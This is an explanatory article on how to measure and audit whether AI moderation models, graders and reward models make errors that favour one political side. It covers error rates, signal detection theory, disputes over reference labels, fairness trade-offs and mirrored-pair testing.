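# One-sided errors in AI judges and moderators on contested questions

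## What does it mean for an AI judge's errors to favour one side?

An AI judge is a model that gives a text a verdict or score for someone to use. Social networks use AI judges to decide which posts to remove, companies use them to mark chatbots' answers, and AI laboratories use them to score a model's answers during training, so that the model learns to produce more of what scores well. All of these judges make mistakes, and on a contested question, such as abortion or a war, the mistakes can affect one side's writers more than the other's. A directional error asymmetry is a difference between the sides in how often the judge errs in a given direction.

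A moderation model is a judge that decides whether a text breaks a content rule. Developers build some of these models specifically for moderation, and *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives Llama Guard and ShieldGemma as examples. Others are general-purpose large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind chatbots) that receive the rule in their instructions. In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use newer AI systems for more of the enforcement on Facebook and Instagram and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). By June, AI was already doing half of the company's content review, according to an Axios report cited in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

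Graders mark answers as right or wrong, score them on a scale, or compare them with a second answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes the pairwise form, in which an LLM reads two answers to one question and decides which is better. Organisations also use graders to oversee other AI systems. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists code review and compliance review among the jobs in which one LLM now audits another.

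A reward model rates an answer with a single number. Lukassen and colleagues explain that it is usually an LLM modified to output a score instead of text. Developers then train another model to produce answers that score high, so the public sees the reward model's errors only as patterns in the trained model's behaviour.

### Counting errors by side

Before anyone can count a judge's errors, someone must decide the right verdict on each text, called the reference label. People dispute these labels too on contested questions, but we will assume for now that they agree. A false positive is a yes from the judge when the reference label is no, and a false negative, or miss, is a no when the reference label is yes.

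The false-positive rate is the number of wrong yeses divided by the number of texts that deserved a no. Wang and colleagues compute it this way for moderation models, dividing the benign comments a model flags by all benign comments. One of their examples is the comment "Yes you are.", which GPT-3.5 Turbo classed as toxic when it stood alone. The false-negative rate is the number of misses divided by the number of texts that deserved a yes. Computing both rates for each side gives four numbers, and the errors are asymmetric if the two sides differ in either rate.

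The effect of a false positive depends on what the judge's "yes" means. For a moderation model, yes means "flag", so a false positive takes down a post that broke no rule. For a grader, yes usually means "accept", so a false positive gives credit to a wrong answer. A high false-positive rate on side A's material therefore hurts A's speakers in moderation but helps A's answers in grading. The convention varies even among graders. Chen and colleagues count a rejection as a yes, so their false alarms are pieces of sound work that an overseer rejected. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts an acceptance as a yes, so its false alarms are wrong answers that were accepted. The "false-alarm rates" in these two studies measure opposite errors, so they can't be compared directly in a table.

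Identifying false positives and false negatives in reward models and pairwise graders takes one more step, because a score becomes a yes or no only when it is compared with something. If one answer supports side A and the other supports side B, "yes" can mean that the model ranks A's answer higher. A false positive then ranks A's answer higher when B's was better, and a false negative does the reverse. Every error therefore helps one side and hurts the other.

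Now take a moderation model that reads 1,000 posts from each side. On each side 100 posts break the rule and 900 do not.

| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 100 | 100 |
| Missed | 10 | 55 |
| Harmless posts | 900 | 900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 55% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| All posts flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |

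The judge makes 100 errors on each side, so its accuracy is 90% on both. Yet it catches 90% of side A's violations and fewer than half of side B's, and a harmless post from side A is twice as likely to be flagged as one from side B. The last row can also mislead. A reviewer who looks only at flagged posts, for instance because only their authors appeal, doesn't see the 55 violations the judge missed on side B. That reviewer finds that half the flags were wrong on each side and may well conclude that the system is even-handed.

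Real moderation models can also have similar accuracy but make opposite kinds of errors. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested a range of models on the same items from seven safety benchmarks, about half harmful and half benign. Gemma-2-9B was 83% accurate, wrongly flagging 27% of benign items and missing about 8% of harmful ones. gpt-4.1-mini was 85% accurate, wrongly flagging 6% of benign items and missing 25% of harmful ones. Hu did not split the items by political side, but a model that behaved like Gemma towards one camp and like gpt-4.1-mini towards the other would be almost equally accurate on both.

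Meta's public figures are averages of this kind. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes the company's response when employees complained in November 2026 that automated moderation was removing legitimate posts. Meta said that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and find 10% more violations, and it called claims of enforcement based on political affiliation baseless. Both figures could be right whether or not the remaining mistakes are evenly split between political sides.

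### Flag rates are a different quantity

In the table the judge flags 18% of side A's posts and 9% of side B's. Many studies have only figures like these, because counting flags requires no reference labels. The trouble is that a flag rate mixes the judge's errors with the base rate, the share of a side's posts that really do break the rule:

flag rate = (1 − miss rate) × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)

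Suppose a judge has the same error rates for both sides, missing 10% of the posts that break the rule and wrongly flagging 10% of those that don't. If 10% of one side's posts break the rule and 30% of the other's do, the judge will flag 18% of the first side's posts and 34% of the second's. This nearly twofold gap comes entirely from the difference in how often the two sides break the rule.

The same equation applies to graders, but *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the direction of the distortion depends on how many answers are truly correct. Its example grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. When fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, false acceptances outnumber false rejections and the reported score is too high; above 75%, it is too low. If one camp's answers are 50% correct and the other's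 are 90% correct, this grader reports 60% and 84%. The weaker camp's score is too high and the stronger camp's is too low, even though the grader's error rates are the same for both. Unequal scores, or unequal distortions of those scores, therefore don't prove that the error rates are unequal.

### Whose side: the speaker or the target

Much moderation concerns attacks on people. In these cases, the speaker's side is the camp of the person who wrote the post, and the attacked side is the camp of the person or group it targets. A wrong flag silences a speaker who broke no rule, while a miss harms the target by leaving abuse up.

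The example's meaning depends on whether A and B are the sides posting or the sides being attacked. If they are the sides posting, the judge favours B, whose members lose fewer harmless posts and get away with more violations. If they are the sides being attacked, the judge favours A, because only 10 of the 100 abusive posts against A stay up, compared with 55 of the 100 against B, and people who criticise A within the rules lose 90 posts, while critics of B lose 45. Both "biased against A" and "biased in favour of A" can describe the same nine rows of numbers, so neither phrase means much until its author says whether A is the side posting or the side being attacked.

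A label for the target's party cannot replace a label for the abuser's party. Most abuse of Republicans may come from Democrats, but Republicans also abuse each other, and these cases cannot be separated in a dataset that records only the target.

### Two ways for the rates to differ

If the miss rate is higher on side B, the judge may need more evidence to flag a B post, or it may be worse at telling B's violations from B's harmless posts. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, distinguishes these two explanations.

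In this model every post gives the judge some amount of evidence that it breaks the rule. Violations give more on average and harmless posts less, but the two bell curves overlap, and the judge answers yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use the textbook estimates for curves of equal width:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

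c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is one minus the miss rate, and the false-alarm rate is the false-positive rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The first quantity, d', is the distance between the two curves, and it measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of case apart. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal when c is zero, and a positive c means the judge is less likely to answer yes.

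On side A, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, d' is 2.56 and c is 0. If c rises to 0.5 while discrimination (d') stays the same, the hit rate falls to the share of the bell curve below 1.28 − 0.5 = 0.78, which is 78%. The false-alarm rate falls to the share below −1.28 − 0.5 = −1.78, which is just under 4%. Misses therefore rise from 10% to about 22%, although the judge is no worse at telling the cases apart. Accuracy also rises, from 90% to about 94%, because harmless posts outnumber violations nine to one. A team that tuned its judge for accuracy alone would count this as progress, even though it presumably leaves the targets of the extra missed posts worse off.

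Weaker discrimination raises both error rates. If d' falls from 2.56 to 1.5 while c stays at 0, for example, both rise to about 23%. As a rule of thumb, then, more misses but fewer false alarms on one side than on the other suggests a threshold difference, while more of both suggests weaker discrimination. Side B in the table shows both effects, with a d' of about 1.52 and a c of about 0.89. Its weaker discrimination alone would put both error rates near 22%, and its higher threshold raises misses to 55% and lowers false alarms to 5%.

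The right repair depends on whether the errors come from the judge's threshold or from gaps in its understanding. A threshold can be moved without teaching the judge anything new. Dong and colleagues, who studied when models judge an action to be warranted, shifted the threshold of several models by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations. They then trained the shift into four of those models, with no significant change in how well the models distinguished warranted actions from unwarranted ones. But if a judge doesn't understand one side's slang or allusions, moving the threshold can only exchange misses for wrong flags.

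Thresholds also move without anyone intending it. Chen and colleagues had five LLM overseers check recommendations, some of which contained a planted error. They varied how detailed an account of the checking came with each recommendation, and whether each piece of evidence was labelled with the option it described. The overseers caught 99% to 100% of the errors throughout. But as the account grew more detailed, the most susceptible overseer went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct work to 96%, while the two frontier models hardly changed. Labelling the evidence greatly reduced these wrongful rejections but did not eliminate them. Cai and colleagues found the opposite shift in graders that check answers against an image. Across 14 graders, adding a plausible explanation cut the rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points; c fell by about 0.4, towards acceptance, with no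 clear change in average d'. Accuracy dropped by less than two points, because the graders also accepted more of the correct answers. Neither team compared opposed camps, but if one camp's answers more often came with a fluent justification, a grader of this kind would pass more of that camp's errors even if it had no political leaning.

Dong and colleagues point out that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the mix of examples, so values of c from different material have no common zero. If side B's violations are mostly veiled insults and side A's are mostly slurs, that difference alone could produce a gap in c. Ruling this out requires a test that holds the material constant. The formulas also cannot distinguish a judge that demands less evidence against side A from one that sees A's posts as more menacing than they are.

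### Strictness, inconsistency and opinions

A judge can be harsh or lenient without being one-sided. In Hu's benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of benign items and missed only 8% of harmful ones, whereas OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of benign items and missed 54% of harmful ones. Their thresholds differ greatly, but if each model applied its own threshold equally to every camp, neither model's errors would favour one side.

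*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in a single experiment. Three LLMs were instructed to adopt politically extreme personas and shown 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups. The sides here are the groups attacked. Annotators had labelled every post hateful, so each failure to detect one is a miss. In Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas detected 66% of attacks on liberals and 56% of attacks on conservatives, while right-wing personas detected 48% and 42%. That is mainly a difference in general strictness. In the larger Llama-3.1-70B, personas missed more attacks on the opposing side than on their own. Left-wing personas missed 30% of attacks on liberals and 45% of attacks on Republicans, while right-wing personas missed 49% and 32%. Every persona saw the same posts, so this reversal cannot come from one group's attacks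 being easier to spot. However, the set held no harmless posts, so it gives no false-positive rates and cannot show whether personas differed in their threshold for calling a post hateful or in their ability to tell hateful posts from harmless ones. On a broader hate-speech set, the 70B model's accuracy was 78.0% without personas and averaged 78.3% with them.

Some judges change their verdict when given the identical text twice. This random inconsistency differs from one-sided error, but a single unlucky pair of verdicts can look like favouritism. To separate the two, Lukassen and colleagues send each original prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on repetition from the share that change when they add a cue that should make no difference, such as a fake citation, and call the result the excess. If a cue flips 20% of verdicts and repetition flips 5%, the excess is 15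 percentage points. A judge that often changes its verdict but ignores the cue has an excess near zero. A consistent judge can still be unfair, because it can repeat the same one-sided error every time. When Hu reran some models with three random seeds, each model's error rates varied by about one percentage point at most, including those of the model that flagged nearly everything.

A model's answers to a political questionnaire are a separate matter from its judgements about whether a post breaks a rule. A model could lean left on every item and still hold both sides to the same standard. The questionnaires are also unreliable. Civelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes of wording shifted models' measured leanings. In their own study, personas changed both the questionnaire answers and the moderation verdicts, so the two are related. But compared with right-wing personas,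 left-wing ones made the 8B model stricter about attacks on everybody, and made the 70B model stricter about attacks on the left and more lenient about attacks on the right.

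## Who decides what counts as an error on a contested question?

Every error rate in the previous section depends on the reference labels being correct, so anyone who rejects the labels will reject the error rates too. An auditor can take labels from a written rule, from fact-checkers, or from a panel with members from both sides. An auditor can also do without labels and check whether the judge treats matched texts alike. How well each method works depends on what the two sides disagree about.

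### Disputes of fact and disputes of value

Whether an approved vaccine causes infertility is a question of fact. One side may be wrong more often than the other on such questions, so a judge that rejects more of that side's claims may be making no mistakes. But research into vaccines won't settle whether a platform should delete a false claim about them, because that is a question of value.

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, tested whether Democrats and Republicans disagree about removing misinformation even when they agree that it is false. They showed false headlines to 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans and told them that fact-checkers had established each one as false. Democrats wanted the social media company to remove the headline 69% of the time, and Republicans 34%. Republicans were also more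 than twice as likely to call removal censorship (65% against 29%). Respondents still rated about 20% of the headlines as accurate, more often when the headline suited their own party. But among respondents who agreed that a headline was false, Democrats were nearly twice as likely to want it removed. Partisan advantage explained only a little of the gap. Democrats were 11 percentage points less willing to remove headlines that favoured their own party, while Republicans were equally reluctant whichever party a headline favoured. *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* also reports that partisan differences over removal persisted among people whose beliefs about the facts were accurate.

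These are preferences, not error rates, but they affect what counts as an error. Suppose a platform removes a false headline. If the reference label records whether the headline is false, the removal is correct. If it records whether the headline should come down, most of the Republicans in this survey would call the removal a false positive. An auditor who grades removals against truth labels is therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that false headlines should be removed.

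### The written rule

The obvious standard for judging a moderation model's errors is the platform's own rule, applied by people trained to read it the same way. According to *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, platforms generally intend their policies for frontline reviewers to be black-and-white codes that leave as little as possible to personal judgement.

Detailed rules make people agree more often. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The first group answered whether they personally felt each post was hateful, and they agreed with each other 74% of the time. The second group had detailed guidelines and agreed 94% of the time. The third had only a short definition of hate speech and agreed about 73% of the time. A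 brief definition apparently leaves people to fall back on their own views.

Labels made this way can show whether a judge applies the rule as written to both sides, but not whether the rule is fair. A rule that banned one camp's favourite insult and allowed the other's would produce lopsided removals even if the judge applied it without error. Röttger and colleagues see a weakness in having to choose which belief to write down, because the choice can leave out people who had no part in it. They also see an advantage in writing the belief down, because anyone can then read it and object.

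Rules also leave some cases undecided. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had people choose between the conflicting decisions of two AI models on posts from the social network Bluesky. Their choices agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. These were hard cases, since the models had disagreed on them.

Reddit's moderators settle such cases with context and custom as well as the written rules. In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, O'Herlihy and Català (2026), who both work at Reddit, used an AI auditor to check whether a moderation model's decisions could be derived from the rules. When the model approved a post that moderators had removed, which counts as a miss against the moderators' labels, the auditor found at least plausible support for the approval about 80% of the time. On 37,286 decisions from the forum r/AskReddit,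 the auditor judged the opposite decision also defensible in 18% of cases when it saw only the rules' titles, but only 7% when it saw the full text with examples and exceptions. The auditor is itself an AI judge, though, and its ratings were compared with human ratings on just 30 cases, with a correlation of 0.66.

O'Herlihy and Català argue that a defensible decision shouldn't count as an error. That seems reasonable for a single decision, but it can hide bias across many. If the rules allow either verdict on 100 posts from each side, a judge could remove all of side A's posts and keep all of side B's, and every decision would be defensible. Detecting this requires comparing how the judge treats the two sides, as well as checking each verdict against the rules.

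The wording of the question put to reviewers also matters. For *Judging facts, judging norms* (2023), Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues wrote simple codes for office clothing, school meals, apartment dogs and online comments. Some participants reported only whether the features each code prohibited were present, and the researchers inferred violations from their answers. Others saw the code and judged directly whether the item broke it. The second group found fewer violations, by an average of under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. Models trained on the feature labels over-predicted violations. An auditor who uses such labels will probably understate a judge's false positives, and if the prohibited features are more common in one camp's ordinary speech, the understatement will be larger for that camp.

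### Fact-checkers and what they choose to check

For factual disputes, an auditor can use the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, which tend to agree. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared *The Washington Post*'s and PolitiFact's assessments of false and misleading statements Donald Trump made as president. The two outlets agreed almost completely on the basic verdict and moderately on how deceptive each statement was.

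This won't satisfy critics who think both organisations lean the same way. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) set out the objection in a response to a US government inquiry into alleged platform bias. They write that most research suggests platforms moderate conservatives more because conservatives share more misinformation. But that research relies on fact-checkers' verdicts or on lists of low-quality news sites. If those classifications are biased, a platform that follows them will look unbiased only because researchers are judging it by the same biased classifications.

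AI-assisted labels can have the same flaw. In *Fact or Fiction?* (Chatrath, Lotif and Raza, 2024), five language models voted on whether news items were factually correct, and human reviewers then checked the results. The researchers scored the same five models against these "gold" labels. Any lean that the models shared and the reviewers missed would have counted as correct.

Selection is a separate problem. Fact-checkers can't check everything, and the *Post* had checked only 77% of the Trump statements that PolitiFact had. The largest study here is by Chuai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?*, who collected 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and Snopes checked between 2008 and 2023. The statements rated false were 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats than those rated true, and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. (Strictly, these are differences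 in odds.)

These figures count which party a statement mentions, not who made it, so they don't show that fact-checkers catch Democrats lying more often. Many of the false statements are attacks. When Chuai and colleagues combined party mentions with words expressing anger, contempt or disgust, the false statements leaned pro-Republican on average and the true ones pro-Democratic. Fact-checkers may look harder for falsehoods that help Republicans, or more such falsehoods may circulate. Chuai and colleagues say they can't distinguish these explanations with their data, because nobody has a representative sample of all circulating misinformation. The study measures the make-up of the checked statements, so it gives no error rate for the fact-checkers.

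The choice of which statements to fact-check can bias a test of an AI judge even if every fact-check is right. Suppose a judge catches 95% of blatant falsehoods and 60% of subtle ones, whichever side they come from. If 80% of the falsehoods that fact-checkers pick from side A are blatant, and 80% of those they pick from side B are subtle, the judge will miss 12% of A's false statements in the test set and 33% of B's. It will look far more lenient towards B, although it treats equally difficult statements identically. Checking more of A's falsehoods without changing the mix would not have this effect, because the miss rate is a share of each side's false statements. But it would make false statements from A more common in the test set than in the world, which would distort any figure that depends on how common they are.

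*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) shows a partial remedy. Its researchers had 356 people rate which party each headline would help if it were true, then drew 33 true and 33 false headlines favouring the left, and the same numbers favouring the right. This equalises the base rates but not the difficulty, which someone would have to measure separately.

### A panel drawn from both sides

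If one side distrusts the experts, an auditor can ask ordinary people from both sides. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) had 1,128 Americans rate 207 news articles from the headline and opening alone, while three fact-checkers researched each article. The average ratings of small, politically balanced groups matched the fact-checkers' average about as well as the fact-checkers matched each other. So on factual questions, a balanced panel can label content about as well as professionals, and its labels are harder to dismiss as partisan.

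Community Notes, the system on the social network X that attaches corrections to posts, applies a similar idea by requiring agreement among diverse users. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that the system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. This figure compares the number of flags by the poster's party, not error rates. Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans share more misleading posts and that political bias can't explain the gap. The agreement requirement makes biased verdicts an unlikely explanation, but it protects less against biased selection, since users choose which posts to challenge. *Request a Note* (2025), a study of how X users ask for notes, cites earlier work showing that users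 mostly challenge posts from the other party, and concludes that neither experts nor crowds can fully avoid political bias in choosing targets.

On questions such as whether a post is toxic, the composition of the panel matters more. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts, then had a group of 173 rate 571 posts. In the first study, the more conservative annotators were, the less racist they found anti-Black posts (a correlation of −0.44) and the more offensive they found swearing (0.17). In the second, conservatives gave posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, higher ratings for both offensiveness and racism. Conservatives were therefore more lenient on some kinds of post and stricter on others.

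Sap and colleagues asked for personal opinions and gave no rule, so these ratings can't be counted as errors. But they show how the choice of annotators can change an error count. If an auditor scored the same set of a model's flags against conservatives' labels and then against liberals', the conservative labels would tend to yield more false positives on anti-Black posts and fewer on posts in African American English. Sap and colleagues also looked for such leanings in Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated somewhat more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17), though the difference narrowly missed conventional statistical significance.

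*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern. In the study, 34 people labeled 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election, and annotators further to the right were slightly more likely to label a post as hate speech. The study's definition of hate speech covered false statements that damage a person's reputation as well as attacks on identity, which may explain some of the difference from Sap's result. Only three of the annotators were Republicans, so this finding is weak evidence.

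Shared guidelines do not remove these differences. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), Republicans and Democrats received the same comments on LGBTQ+ news and the same instructions, but still disagreed about which comments were positive or negative towards LGBTQ+ people. Bringing in members of the group under attack is not enough either, though they may know best what an insult means. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), outsiders rated content about Asian people as less toxic than group members did, but rated content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic. Replacing outsiders with group members would therefore increase the number of posts labelled toxic for Asian people and reduce it for the other groups.

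Balancing a panel doesn't settle a dispute over values, either. In Appel and colleagues' survey, a panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans would have cast about 51% of its votes for removing the false headlines, so a small change in membership could reverse the label. On a panel of three, the chance of a majority for removal would be about 62% with two Democrats and 43% with two Republicans, if members voted independently at the survey's average rates. When a vote is this close, reporting the split probably makes more sense than recording one verdict as the truth. A judge's errors can then be counted separately against each camp's labels. If they look one-sided under both sets of labels, that finding doesn't depend on whose values are right.

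### Matched texts instead of labels

A mirrored pair is two texts that differ only in the side they support, attack or come from. If a moderation model flags "Democrats are vermin" and passes "Republicans are vermin", it has broken any rule that protects both parties equally. An auditor can establish this without deciding whether calling people vermin is hateful, which makes mirrored pairs attractive for disputes about values.

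The method measures inconsistency. When the verdicts differ, at least one must be wrong, but the pair doesn't show which, so the method can't give a false-positive or false-negative rate. A judge that wrongly flags both texts passes the test because its verdicts match.

The method also assumes that both texts in a mirrored pair deserve the same verdict, so it avoids the argument about the right verdict only among people who accept that assumption. For factual claims, the assumption is often false. "Unemployment fell under this president" may be true of one president and false of the next. Identical words can also mean different things depending on who says them and who hears them, as with the reclaimed slur that Sap and colleagues give as an example. And someone who believes that rules should protect a vulnerable minority more strongly than a majority will not accept that attacks on the two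 are equivalent.

### When one side breaks the rule more often

Even if everyone accepts the labels, there is still disagreement about what equal treatment means whenever the two sides break the rule at different rates. Suppose each side writes 2,000 posts, and 20% of A's and 5% of B's break the rule. The moderation model misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless posts on each side.

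| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-breaking posts | 400 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 360 | 90 |
| Harmless posts | 1,600 | 1,900 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| All posts flagged | 440 (22%) | 185 (9.25%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 82% | 49% |

Both sides can complain even though the model has the same error rates for each. A's speakers see the model flag their posts more than twice as often as B's. B's speakers can reply that most of the flags on their posts are wrong, while those on A's are usually right. Flags on B's posts are less reliable because B has fewer violations to catch and more harmless posts that the model can flag by mistake.

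The last row of the table is called precision. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that ties it to the error rates and the base rate:

false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The flag-rate equation in the previous section has two terms, the right flags and the wrong flags. Wrong flags divided by right flags must equal (1 − precision) ÷ precision, which for side A is 80 ÷ 360, or 0.22. Substituting the two terms into this equality and rearranging gives the formula.

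Under the formula, making B's flags as reliable as A's while keeping the miss rate at 10% requires a false-positive rate of about 1% on side B, compared with 5% on side A. A harmless post from A would then be almost five times as likely to be flagged as one from B. The model may not be able to achieve both rates on side B. If the developers can only raise B's threshold, the bell-curve calculation from the previous section gives a false-positive rate of about 0.8% on side B but a miss rate of about 30%, three times A's.

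If base rates differ between the two sides and precision is equal, the formula implies that the false-positive rates or the miss rates must differ. This holds for any useful model, however accurate, unless it never flags a harmless post, in which case its precision is 100% on both sides.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for judges that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. The first of its three conditions is calibration on each side, so that, for example, 70% of the posts given a 70% chance of breaking the rule really do break it. The second is that rule-breaking posts get the same average score on both sides, and the third is that harmless posts do too. All three can hold together only if rule-breaking is equally common on both sides or the judge predicts perfectly. Approximate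 versions of the conditions conflict too, and human decision-makers face the same limits.

Both papers responded to a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true. In the data Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so equally reliable ratings had to produce different error rates.

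### Equal error rates or equal precision?

The argument for equal error rates begins with fairness to people who followed the rule. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that harmless members of one group have done nothing to warrant higher risk scores than harmless members of another. In moderation, a speaker on side A who broke no rule shouldn't face a greater risk of removal because other people on side A broke it. If A and B are instead the sides under attack, equal miss rates mean the platform is equally likely to catch abuse against members of either side.

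Equal precision matters most to people who act on the verdict. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that when a score means different things for two groups, a decision-maker has an incentive to treat the groups differently. A human reviewer who learns that 82% of flags on A's posts are right but only 49% of those on B's may start to approve B's flagged posts, including real violations. Similarly, someone who relies on answers an AI grader marks "correct" would like that mark to be equally trustworthy whichever camp the answer supports.

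A third standard, equal flag rates, has the advantage of needing no reference labels. Chouldechova considers it suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending, and it is hard to justify here for the same reason. In the example, the platform could equalize the rates only by leaving up many of A's violations, flagging many more of B's harmless posts, or some of both. The standard makes sense only if one believes the two sides break the rule equally often.

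Error rates are better than precision for finding out whether a judge treats the sides differently, because precision would differ in the example even if the judge never knew which side a post came from. But error rates and base rates are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. If both sides in the table really broke the rule 5% of the time, but the labellers wrongly marked 300 of A's harmless posts as violations, A's base rate would appear to be 20%. A model that had learned the labellers' habits, and flagged those 300 posts as readily as the real violations, would produce exactly the figures in the table, with equal error rates for both sides. Measured against the true labels, it would have flagged 350 of A's 1,900 harmless posts, or 18%, compared with 5% of B's harmless posts. The table would not show this, so someone would have to relabel a sample of A's posts, using reviewers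 whom A's side had reason to trust.

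## How do you audit a judge for one-sided errors?

An auditor needs two kinds of test material. Mirrored pairs, which differ only in the side they take, show whether the side itself changes the verdict, but they are artificial, so the result may not hold in actual use. A labelled sample of real posts or answers shows how often the judge errs on each side in actual use. However, real material differs between the sides in many ways at once, so a gap in error rates may be caused by something other than the side.

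### Fix the decision and the sides

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a moderation model protects two parties equally under a rule against calling people subhuman for their politics. The sides are the parties attacked, and yes means "flag". Before testing, the auditor should write this down, along with the source of the reference labels, the method for deciding which party a post attacks, and the model's exact version and instructions. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, recommends such a record for every comparison an auditor intends to report, and treats a change to any item as the start of a new audit. That is strict, but vendors update models often, and a result from an earlier version may not hold for the current one.

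The auditor should also decide in advance how large a gap would matter, because with enough data an audit will find that almost any judge treats the sides slightly differently. Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed beforehand, instead of whether it differs from zero. Lukassen and colleagues set their tolerance at five percentage points. How cautious the test should be depends on its use. A regulator about to fine a company needs strong protection against a false accusation, whereas a developer looking for early signs of trouble should accept more false alarms to miss fewer real problems.

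An auditor can test a single model or the whole system around it. In many systems, simple rules settle the clear cases and an LLM handles the rest. Crayton, who studied the automatic scoring of chatbot answers, used such a system, and in one audit it sent 48% of the answers to the LLM. A side's error rate is then an average of the components' error rates, weighted by how many of that side's texts each component handles. Suppose the rules wrongly flag 2% of the harmless posts they decide and the LLM wrongly flags 10% of those it decides, whichever party the posts attack. If the LLM decides 20% of the harmless posts that attack party A and 60% of those that attack party B, the system will wrongly flag 3.6% of the first group and 6.8% of the second, even though each component treats the parties alike. An auditor who tests only the LLM will miss this difference, so it is better to audit the final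 decision and record which component made it.

### Mirrored pairs and excess error

To make mirrored pairs, the auditor writes templates with a gap for the side, such as "[Party] voters are vermin", and fills in each party in turn. Some templates should break the rule, and others should be harmless, such as harsh criticism or a quotation of abuse by someone condemning it. A set with only one kind can mislead. When Cai and colleagues added the plausible explanations, graders accepted more correct answers but also more wrong ones. On a test with only correct answers, this would have looked like pure improvement.

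HateCheck, a public test suite for hate-speech detectors, contains many such templates. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, took the 421 that exist in identical form for seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Of these, 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each group g they computed an excess error:

excess error of g = (1/T) × Σ over templates t of [e(t,g) − mean of e(t,h) over the other groups h]

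T is the number of templates, and e is 1 if the judge gets that version wrong and 0 otherwise. The auditor computes the figure once over the hateful templates to compare misses, and once over the harmless ones to compare wrong flags.

If the judge misses the women's version of a hateful template and catches the other six, the template adds 1 to the women's total and subtracts one sixth from each other group's. If it misses all seven versions, the template adds 1 − 1 = 0 to every total. A difficult template can't make the judge seem to treat one group worse than another, because every group's version is equally difficult. The even-handed judge in the previous section seemed lenient towards side B only because fact-checkers had picked subtler falsehoods from that side. On templates like these, its excess would be zero, apart from chance.

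Excess errors are relative and always add up to zero across the groups. If the judge misses violations in the women's versions 10 percentage points more often and treats the other six groups alike, the excess is 10 points for women and −1.7 for each of the others. The negative figures don't mean that the judge is especially good at catching violations in those groups' versions. With only two sides, the formula reduces to the difference between their error rates. Auditors should also report each group's error rate, since a judge that missed every violation would have an excess of zero for every group.

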